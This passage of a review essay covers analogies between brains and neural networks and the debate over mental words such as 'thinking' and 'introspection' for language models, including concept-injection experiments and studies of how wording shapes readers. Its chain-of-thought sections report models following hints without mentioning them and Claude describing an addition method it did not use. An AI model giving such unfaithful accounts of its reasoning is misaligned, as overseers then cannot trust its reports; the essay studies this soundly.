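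That proviso is the main weakness of the theory. In 1997 Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over time, so they assumed a separate signal for each moment after the light. Different assumptions lead to different predicted errors, and a theorist who can choose freely among them can explain many results after the fact. The theory is more convincing when researchers choose the representation before the experiment.

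### From one prediction to many

Influence later ran the other way, from engineering to neuroscience. In 2017 engineers improved the performance of artificial agents with a new version of the algorithm, which learns the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) then asked whether dopamine neurons do the same.

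In one form of the method, many predictors learn side by side, each with one learning rate for positive errors, a⁺, and another for negative errors, a⁻. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 10 or 0. A predictor stops changing on average when its upward and downward steps balance:

a⁺ × (10 − V) = a⁻ × V

With equal rates, V settles at 5, the average. If a⁺ is three times a⁻, V settles at 7.5, and if it is a third of a⁻, V settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 is better than expected for the predictors at 2.5 and 5, and worse than expected for the one at 7.5. If dopamine neurons work this way, the same reward should excite some and suppress others, and the neurons that need a larger reward to excite them should also be more sensitive to positive errors than to negative ones.

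Dabney and colleagues found both patterns in existing recordings from mice. The link between them is the more persuasive result, because noise or ordinary variety among cells could explain why neurons differ but gives no reason to expect the two differences to go together. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reported a similar link in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex. It also reported that neurons there differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, and that the theory doesn't explain all the variety among these cells.

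Lowet and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, recorded from the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons. Destroying the striatum's dopamine input disrupted information about the spread of rewards but left information about their average intact. Two types of striatal cell, D1 and D2, tended to represent the upper and lower ends of the range, respectively. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* builds on this division by giving each cell type its own set of predicted values, but it leaves out some known biology, including evidence that D2 cells represent value with the sign reversed.

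The match therefore covers how the brain calculates and uses an error in predicted reward, but not the rest of learning. An artificial agent can use the same error and still change its weights by backpropagation.

### Detectors found in networks and then in mice

In vision, researchers described a component in neural networks before anyone reported a similar one in a brain. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examined InceptionV1, a network trained to recognise objects, and found 15 units in one early layer that unexpectedly responded to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side of a small region and smooth, low-frequency content on the other. A sharply focused bird's head against a blurred background has this structure.

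The weights showed how the network builds these units. In the previous layer, one group of units responds to fine detail at any angle and another responds to smooth areas. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-detail group on one side and negative weights on the other, and the reverse for the smooth group. Rotating this arrangement gives detectors for different angles. Units in the next layer use the detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also found such units in several other networks, in each case about 30% of the way through the layers.

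In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026; preprint 2023), Ding, Tran and colleagues found a close parallel without looking for one. They recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to create, for each neuron, 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but should all excite it strongly. When the mice saw these images, the neurons' responses averaged 75% of the response to their single best image, not far from the researchers' target of 85%.

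For many neurons, the images had two parts. One kept a fixed pattern, and in the other the neuron responded to almost any patch of a particular texture. Images that the researchers built with this structure produced 86% of the response to the original set, compared with 31% for images made entirely of texture. About 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part.

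The similarity is more specific than a good brain score because it concerns what single cells and units respond to, and tests on living animals confirmed the main structure. But the evidence that these neurons favour the edges of objects comes from running the predictive network on over a million image crops, not from recordings. It may also be that almost any system would learn this preference from natural images, since focus and texture often change where one object ends and another begins. In that case, mice and networks share a solution to a common problem but could still implement it through different mechanisms.

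The evidence about how the cortex constructs these responses is much weaker than the evidence for dopamine, where researchers have altered the proposed signal in animals and changed what the animals learned. Ding and colleagues examined wiring using a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a microscopic map of its synapses. Neurons tended to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that sent signals to them, as expected if the cortex builds complex responses from simpler ones. But the increase was only slightly larger than in nearby pairs of neurons with no synapse between them (0.16 against 0.14 on the researchers' scale), and the connected pairs involved just 19 sending neurons. Nobody has yet shown that the two-part neurons combine one group of inputs tuned to fine detail with another tuned to smooth areas, as the units in InceptionV1 do. A more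 complete map of the synapses would let researchers check this.

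## The words thinking, understanding and introspection applied to model internals

The name "high-low frequency detector" describes what a unit responds to, and anyone can check it by showing the network more pictures. Names such as "planning", "workspace" and "introspection" describe human abilities and are harder to check, because each word covers several properties and an experiment usually measures only one or two.

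### Wishful mnemonics and suggestive definitions

AI researchers have complained about such names for fifty years. In 1976 Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a comic paper about his field's bad habits, including his own. One habit was using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what the programmer would like part of a program to do, such as "understand", instead of what it does (Paine, 2009).

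McDermott criticized programs that stored facts as labelled links, such as an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. HAPPINESS is only a label with nothing inside it, though a reader may feel that such a program knows something about happiness. McDermott advised programmers to replace the important names with meaningless symbols and see whether they still admired the program. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, he wrote, the stored fact "looks much more dubious". *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, quotes this advice and adds that once the English names are gone, nobody can work out from the rest of the program what they were.

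Some names for parts of trained networks do better on McDermott's test. If the Anthropic team that built the Jacobian lens had called its "spider" and "ant" vectors 41 and 87, swapping them would still have changed the model's answer about legs from 8 to 6. Another team could also recover the names from the texts that activate each vector and the words it promotes. "Global workspace" does less well. Under a meaningless name, the J-space would still hold concepts that the model can report and reuse, but nobody would assume that it connects specialised modules, the part of the analogy that Butlin and colleagues doubted.

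Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticize "suggestive definitions", which give a technical meaning to a word that already has an everyday one. The term then suggests the everyday meaning without any argument for it. Their examples include "thought vectors", a "consciousness prior" and algorithms for "curiosity" and "fear". Once such a term is established, later writers will confuse readers whether they use it or replace it. Lipton and Steinhardt also use Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for words with several meanings, such as "thinking" and "attention". Two papers that use the same suitcase word can appear to disagree when they have measured different things.

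Lipton and Steinhardt accept some comparisons with living things. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that switches off random units, for putting its long comparison with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation". Readers could see where the idea came from without mistaking the comparison for evidence that the method works.

Murray Shanahan gave a related warning in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He argues that someone who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text people have written. "The model knows that it was Neil Armstrong" is convenient shorthand, but it can make people forget how different the model is from a person who knows things. Shanahan's rewording describes the model's task but not how the model performs it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example,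 predicts the last digit of a sum by calculating it. The statement that a model "just predicts words", when it means that nothing more complicated happens inside, is also a claim about mechanism that needs evidence.

### Thinking

A person who is thinking goes through steps, mostly in private, that lead to a conclusion. If they honestly report those steps, a listener expects that the steps took place and that the conclusion depended on them. The visible counterpart in language models is chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. Models often answer better when they write this text first, and many companies and researchers call it "thinking" or "reasoning".

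In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking", partly because of how developers train the models. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote some text and then an answer, and training made the whole sequence more likely if the answer was right, whether or not the steps before it were. An earlier version, R1-Zero, tended to mix English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added training and filtering to make R1's text easier to read. R1's text looks like a person's working partly because DeepSeek wanted it to, so the resemblance is weak evidence about what the model computes.

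DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment", when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that people say "aha" when their state of mind changes, but the model has no such state, and its next run differs from the last only in having one more input token. Their argument shows that the word alone isn't evidence of a realisation, but it doesn't rule out a change inside the model. The activations that led the model to write "aha" may already have encoded that an approach had failed, and attention lets later positions retrieve them. Researchers would have to examine the activations to find out whether this happened.

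Their main claim is narrower. They accept that the text helps the model, and they ask whether a reader can treat it as a series of steps that logically leads to the answer, not whether it resembles human reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* makes this question testable by checking separately whether the final answer was correct and whether the text was a valid derivation of it. A valid derivation can still be a false report of how the model computed the answer, as Claude's explanation of its addition was.

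*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a true report operationally. A chain of thought is "faithful" if it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. If the model relies on a step, changing that step should predictably change the answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a test of this kind thousands of times on Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. They began with problems the model had solved correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there.

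| Type of problem | Accuracy without interference | Cases in which the error reached the answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics figure comes from changes to numbers and operations, and the other two come from misleading sentences, so the kind of error could explain the pattern. Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations. Misleading sentences in school mathematics reached the answer in only 6.5% of cases, while changed numbers in harder arithmetic did so in 64.5%. The problem's difficulty for the model therefore matters much more than the kind of error. The 40.9% figure may be too high, because human readers checked one sample of those cases and reclassified 40% of them as cases where the model ignored the error.

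This model, then, often depends on individual written steps to reach its answer on hard problems, but mostly does not on easy ones. This agrees with earlier research. The studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to answer correctly.

The study also shows that a mental description can depend on the measurement. When an error didn't reach the answer, Jia and Mu had another language model judge whether the model had ignored the error or had noticed and corrected it. With one set of instructions, the judge classified 4.0% of these cases as ignoring the error, and with another set 89.2%. A reported rate at which the model "catches its own mistakes" therefore depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. The judge's instructions didn't affect the measurement of whether an error had reached the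 answer, and two human readers agreed on that question in all 500 cases they checked.

Even when a written step affects the answer, the text may not describe how the model computed it. Jia and Mu say that they measured only the text's influence on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews other experiments in which models frequently followed a hint in the question without mentioning it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine models and found that their activations often indicated a settled answer well before the text reached one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that steps written after the answer is settled have little effect on it.

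One proposal is to call the text an "externalized computational state", which fits the evidence fairly well. Someone adding a long column of figures may write down subtotals and use them later. The subtotals are part of the calculation, but they don't show how the person did each sum.

### Understanding

Someone who understands a passage can usually explain it, apply it to a new case, and notice when a later sentence contradicts it. In machine learning, as Lipton and Steinhardt point out, "language understanding" and "reading comprehension" were once names for grand challenges and now refer to accurate predictions on particular datasets. This operational definition is convenient, but a model can satisfy it without having any of those abilities. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a study of one dataset of questions about news articles, in which a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the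 questions, so a model could do well without connecting any two sentences. Only 2% of the questions required more than one sentence, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer report in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023) that the language model BERT did nearly as well as people at choosing the assumption that links a reason to a conclusion. But it was relying on cues such as the word "not", and when researchers removed the cues, it did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer also cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Fifty-one per cent said that it could. The split probably reflects disagreement about what "understand" means as well as about the models, since the question did not define "nontrivial".

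Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz suggest looking inside the model and grading what is there. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they distinguish three grades:

- Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that responds to the same thing in its many different forms.
- State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between such features that represent facts and keep up with changes.
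- Principled understanding requires a circuit that works out a whole set of facts, so that the model doesn't have to memorise each one.

Experiments described earlier provide evidence for some of these. The swap of France for China in the workspace study suggests that one representation supports many facts. Claude also uses its "6 plus 9" feature outside arithmetic, which suggests it has a general method for finding last digits. Both results are stronger evidence than a test score, because a cue such as the word "not" wouldn't make several answers change correctly after an intervention.

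The grades still leave out much of what "understanding" implies about a person. Someone who understands addition can usually say how they reached a sum and check it another way. Claude added correctly but described a method it hadn't used. Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise that a model can run several mechanisms in parallel, some based on a principle and some on shortcuts. A researcher who finds the principled circuit therefore still doesn't know whether it will determine the next answer. They conclude that the understanding in these models is real in their sense but radically different from ours.

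### Planting a concept to test introspection

Introspection is learning about one's own mind without watching one's own behaviour. People are worse at it than they think. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour and sincerely believe them. A language model can also produce convincing descriptions of an inner life, because its training text contains so many of them. Asking it questions therefore can't establish whether it has any access to its own states.

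Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by changing a model's activations in a known way and checking whether its reports changed too. Lindsey, who also led the study of Claude's addition, calls the method concept injection. It is a form of steering:

1. Make a vector for a word such as "bread" by subtracting the model's average activations for other words.
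2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream while asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. Count a success only if the reply makes sense, claims a detection, names the concept, and claims the detection before using the word.

The last requirement is there because a steered model may write the word and then draw a conclusion from its own text. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

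Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is too low to account for the 20%.

Lindsey tested whether concept vectors simply make the model more likely to say yes. He added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. He also tested whether the model claimed a detection because this let it talk about the injected concept. Even when told to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still claimed a detection in 9 of 50 trials. The opening explanation of the experiment did matter. When he left it out and asked only whether the model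 was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injection.

Another experiment didn't require the model to detect an injection. Lindsey asked it for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually answered that the word was an accident and apologised. If he had added the vector for "bread" to its activations while it processed the sentence, it more often answered that the word was intended and gave an invented reason. Adding the vector after the reply didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text.

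Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and it must do so without relying on text the model has already written. The model must also have an internal representation of the state as a state. For example, a tendency to say "love" isn't enough, and the model must represent something like "a thought about love". He acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

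In his abstract, he accordingly claims "some functional introspective awareness" and calls it highly unreliable. In a recap near the end of the paper, he again calls it unreliable but omits "functional", and describes the findings as "direct evidence" that models have introspective awareness. By his own definition, the evidence is only partly direct. Anyone who quotes the recap will therefore pass on a stronger claim than the one in the abstract.

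### Simpler explanations

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large public models. Depending on the layer, up to 53.9% of Qwen3-235B's usable replies included a claim to detect an injection, but no more than 13.9% named the right concept at any layer. If detection gave the model access to the concept, its wrong guesses should often be close to the right one, such as "boat" for "ocean", but 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

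They also used stricter controls. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. They then concentrated on settings where this bias was low. Even in one of those, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it answered yes in 16.3% of usable replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some effect remains, but a good part of the raw detection rate may come from a tendency to say yes to strange questions.

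In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) noticed that "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual here" were true on exactly the same trials in the original design. They separated the two by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced the original pattern, but they often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even with a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. A general sensitivity to anything irregular would explain these results.

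Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models in the original study, and they don't claim that language models can't introspect. Their example of a system that would pass the test without introspecting is a short rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Its reports would be accurate, would depend on the state they describe, and would not rely on anything the system had written. It would therefore meet all of Lindsey's conditions except the requirement that the system represent the state as a state, which is the one his experiments don't directly demonstrate.

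In some studies, a model learns to predict labels that researchers have calculated from its own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text predicted these labels about as well as the model did, so the model may have been responding to the text. Concept injection is a better test in this respect, because the injected vector does not appear in the input.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress other features, called gates, that normally make the model answer no. The circuit is absent before the model is trained as an assistant. In another model, the ability to detect injections appeared during the stage of training that compares better and worse responses.

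For 23.3% of pairs of detectable concepts, moving the activations from concept A towards concept B triggered a detection, and so did moving them from B towards A. If one direction in the activations decided the answer, the two moves should have had opposite effects, so this result is evidence against the idea that some vectors merely point towards "yes". But the circuit looks much like the sensitivity to irregularity that Singh and colleagues proposed. It detects irregularity in the model's own activations, and largely separate mechanisms in later layers identify the concept. The studies therefore agree on the facts more than their titles suggest, and differ mainly on whether this kind of detection should be called introspection.

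### The case for mental words

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of the opposite mistake, which they call anthropocentric bias. One form is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when something incidental kept the model from showing it. For example, when researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, its rate of detecting injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The lower detection rate reflected Gemma's training to deny having thoughts as well as its ability to detect an injection.

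The other form of the bias is to dismiss an ability because the model exercises it in an unfamiliar way. Claude, for example, can add, though it uses a different method from the one schoolchildren use. A difference in mechanism is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the ability, though critics of mental vocabulary sometimes treat it as such.

Daniel Dennett defended mental words more generally with the "intentional stance", in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer does better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by following its circuits. Dennett held that when this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs in the only sense that matters. If he is right, we can use mental words for a system without first finding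 a human-like mechanism in it.

On Dennett's view, some mental descriptions are unacceptable because they predict badly. Saying that Claude had planned to end a line with "light" correctly predicted that the words before the rhyme would change too. Treating Claude's account of its addition as honest testimony predicts a carrying step that didn't appear in the tracing. Treating Gemma-2's written steps as its thinking predicts that an error in one of them will usually spoil the answer, but in school mathematics this happened in fewer than one case in twenty. The intentional stance therefore supports "planned" in the first example and gives little support to the other two descriptions.

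Neutral wording can also hide a similarity between models and people if it is used only for models. Lederman and Mahowald point out that their results resemble Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal that something is unusual comes with an invented story about what it is. If that account is right, "anomaly detection followed by a guess" describes some human introspection as well. The account is only one influential theory of human introspection, and a shared pattern of success and error is only a functional similarity. Even so, the resemblance is a reason not to hold models to a standard that people don't meet.

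The word "introspection" has also helped researchers design experiments, including the tests that weakened the claim that models introspect. A researcher who thought only of "vector-induced yes responses" would have had little reason to ask whether a model can tell its own state from another model's. Singh and colleagues took their two requirements, access that an outsider lacks and a representation of one's own state, from research on how people monitor their own minds.

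Replacement terms carry assumptions too. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest "derivational trace" as a neutral name for the text before an answer, but the name implies that the text derives the answer, which they doubt. "Intermediate tokens", which they also use, carries fewer assumptions.

### One claim at three strengths

Newspapers might summarise the injection experiment as "Claude noticed a thought that researchers had planted in its mind". That sentence could mean at least three things, and they need different evidence:

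| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| When a researcher added a concept vector at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it in about 20% of trials | Counts from trials with and without the vector, and a fixed rule for scoring replies | Lindsey provides both |
| Opus 4.1 has a mechanism that responds to unusual activations and causes it to report them | Parts of the model whose removal stops the reports but leaves its answers to other questions unchanged | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes such a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, but not in Opus 4.1 |
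| Opus 4.1 introspects on its own thoughts | A representation of the model's own state, distinct from that state, which the model uses for more than answering this one question | Nobody has found one |

An experiment could test the claim about introspection by injecting a concept that interferes with another task. For example, a researcher could add the vector for "bread" while a model reads a description of a customer and guesses what they bought at a bakery. A model that only detects a disturbance might report that something is unusual and still guess bread. A model that represented the disturbance as a foreign influence on its own state could correct for it and guess cake. It should do so when the vector is the only reason to think of bread, but not when the description mentions bread. The researcher could then ablate the proposed representation. If the model lost both the report and the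 correction, the case for introspection would be much stronger. If it lost only the report, the evidence would support only the claim about a mechanism.

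## How mental language affects readers

People who object to words such as "thinks" and "understands" argue that the words are wrong, and often also that they mislead readers. Researchers can test whether the words mislead by giving people different descriptions of the same system. A survey of what people believe about chatbots can't show this, because the respondents have used chatbots as well as read about them. A count of mental words in newspapers can't either, because it doesn't measure what readers conclude.

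Readers overestimate a system if they believe it can do something it can't, or rely on it when they shouldn't. Most experiments instead measure something easier, such as which product people say they would trust.

### Changing the description

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products, including a language tutor, a legal adviser and a delivery truck, and wrote two short pitches for each. One pitch used human or biological language and the other avoided it. An email assistant, for example, ran on "artificial intelligence" in one pitch and "automatic pattern matching" in the other. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one with each kind of pitch, and chose the product they would trust more.

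When they thought of themselves as users, they chose the product with the human-like pitch 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51.0%. If the choices were independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a large overall effect is unlikely. When asked which product would give better output, they chose the one with the human-like pitch 50.9% of the time.

The pitches used four kinds of language: words for knowing and deciding, words for acting independently, words for communicating, and biological metaphors such as "neurons" and "synapses". The biological metaphors most resemble the brain analogies that machine-learning researchers use, and they did not raise trust. Summed across the products, participants chose the biological pitch 601 times and the neutral one 642 times.

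Words for knowing and deciding did have a statistically significant advantage, but it came entirely from the first of two studies, where participants chose pitches with these words 56.5% of the time. The figure fell to 49.8% in the second study, when Inie and colleagues used this kind of language for different products. The original products, recommendation systems and personal assistants, still did better with human-like pitches, which now used words for acting independently, so the type of product may matter more than the type of word. Testing four kinds of language also creates about a 19% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

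The neutral pitches also caused misunderstandings. One participant said they would trust the assistant described as using "automatic pattern matching" with their data "more than any AI", not realising that it was AI. Another preferred a product because they thought it didn't use neural networks, but the neutral pitch had just called them "weighted networks". So removing a familiar metaphor can leave readers with false beliefs.

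A pitch of under 80 words may be too short to change readers' views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used seven or eight pages of edited articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, 718 people answered questions on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will match human doctors and teachers.

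Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another, so it can provide evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test can't do. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

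Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative (Bayes factor 147,324), so a single reading session can change answers to these questions. They also became less confident in safety testing, but some of that change may be due to differences between the questions asked before and after reading. The comparison between the two wordings doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions. However, the warnings argued openly for a conclusion, and a survey that detects the effect of an argument could still miss the smaller effect of a choice of verb.

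Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation with a chatbot and counted the human-like expressions they used. The two versions of the articles again made little difference, but people who had read the warnings used more such expressions afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, although their Bayes factor of 2.7 is weak by the usual standards.

Changing a single word can have a narrow effect on readers. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The label made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the AI in three scenarios (3.50 against 3.52 on a five-point scale) or to their overall acceptance of the technology. Readers of the "trustworthy" version agreed more that such systems "care about our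 well-being", a difference that would remain significant after correcting for the eight items tested. But their guidelines said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", and Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that this sentence, rather than the label, may have produced the difference.

### Presenting a model as a companion

The clearest effect comes from an experiment that changed more than the wording. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, assigned 470 people to watch a video of under five minutes, or no video. The videos presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7:

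| Capacities | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The increase was about half a point for cognitive and emotional capacities. It persisted when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, and it appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604. Still, the companion group's ratings of emotional capacities stayed close to the bottom of the scale.

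The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mental language, because the videos differed in content as well as wording. The companion video described models as possible social partners with intentions, which is a claim about what the models are. This may be why Chen and colleagues found a change where Hou and colleagues mostly did not. Another possible reason is that Hou and colleagues asked different questions, about social consequences and human jobs. A person can come to believe that a chatbot has intentions without changing their views on either.

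People who watched the companion video gave the lowest rating for trust in the models' answers, 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the video about tools. In the second study, participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Their answers agreed with Theta's 76.6% of the time in the companion group and between 74.4% and 75.8% of the time in the other three groups, with no significant difference between groups.

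Half of Theta's responses contradicted themselves, which makes this test a better measure of overestimation than a question about trust. Participants agreed with these responses 62.3% of the time on average, but only 57.1% of the time if they had seen the video about machines. This suggests that a mechanical description can make people somewhat more alert to errors. The companion group did not differ noticeably from the others, so the test doesn't show that a description in mental terms makes people less alert.

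### What people already attribute to language models

Surveys measure what people believe after years of news, advertising and conversations with chatbots. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 Americans in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). About 57% chose a number above 1.

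That figure makes belief in machine consciousness sound more common than it was. The 57% includes people who chose 2, and half of all participants chose 6 or lower. Someone who chose 3 may only have meant that they couldn't rule it out. Participants gave much higher average ratings for intelligence, including reasoning and planning (59), than for experiences such as fear and happiness (12). In this survey, 43% gave the lowest possible rating for consciousness, up from 33% in a survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) carried out 13 months earlier. The later survey also included a task with advice from ChatGPT, so the increase may not reflect a change in public opinion.

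Surveys of whether people think language models are conscious can't show how much mental language contributed to those beliefs. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reviews a survey in which people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to language models. Those people may have read more about AI, seen a chatbot write "I think" or "I'm sorry" hundreds of times through daily use, or both. The belief could also have led to the familiarity, if people who see a mind in a chatbot enjoy using it more.

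Some evidence suggests that a system's own behaviour also affects how human-like it seems. Colombatto and colleagues cite a finding that reading as few as three answers from a language model leads people to attribute greater mental capacities to it. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a model's apparent knowledge did less to make it seem conscious than its expressions of emotion and its reflections on itself. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions and found that the warmth people perceived in a model predicted how human-like it seemed to them, but its competence did not. A newspaper could describe a model that seems warm in entirely mechanical terms, and its readers might still find the model human-like when they used it.

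Using a model can also make it seem less capable. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, people who had seen the companion video gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities if they had already worked with Theta's answers (5.41 versus 5.83). Theta was unusually unreliable, so a more reliable model might not have had this effect.

People who attribute a mind to a model do not necessarily rely on it more. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT and let them change their answers. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice, and the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship. Those who rated it as more intelligent took more advice. Higher ratings for consciousness were still correlated with more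 reported trust in ChatGPT in general (0.25), so reported trust is an imperfect measure of how much people rely on its advice.

These results are correlations, and the task could not reveal harmful overreliance. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers, so following it did not lower their accuracy on average. Still, the results are a reason not to treat all mental words alike. If the relationship is causal, readers who come to believe that a model "reasons" may follow its advice more often, but those who come to believe that it "feels" may not.

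### Counting mental language

Even a small effect on each reader could matter if mental language is common, so it's useful to know how common it is. Searching for a fixed list of words, such as "knows", would miss sentences that present a machine as a person in other ways. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) measured such language with a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words.

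The program hides the system's name in a sentence and compares how well human pronouns ("he" or "she") and non-human ones ("it") fit the gap. The score is the logarithm of the human pronouns' probability divided by the non-human ones', so a positive score means that the sentence reads more like one about a person. Suppose that when "the model" is hidden in "The model struggles to remember earlier instructions", human pronouns have a probability of 0.30 and non-human ones 0.10. The ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. For "The model runs on one graphics card", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, which gives a score of about −3.0.

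Cheng and colleagues report that the scores agree with human judgements. They applied the measure to 15 years of research papers and to news articles about them. The papers' scores rose steadily, and papers about language models scored highest. News headlines scored higher than the papers they cited.

The measure depends on the words around a name rather than on what the writer is claiming. "The model does not understand jokes" would probably score as human-like, even though it denies the ability, because people are the usual subject of "understand". The score also depends on the text that the masked model was trained on. If that text often describes software as "learning", "it" will be a likely word before that verb, and an old metaphor will score lower than a new one. The measure can also miss a label such as "neural network", because the program hides the name and uses only the words around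 it.

Headlines are also short, so their writers tend to make the system the subject of an active verb, as in "AI beats doctors at spotting tumours". A paper has room to mention the researchers who built and tested the system. Length may explain some of the difference between headlines and papers, and the article under a headline may be worded more carefully.

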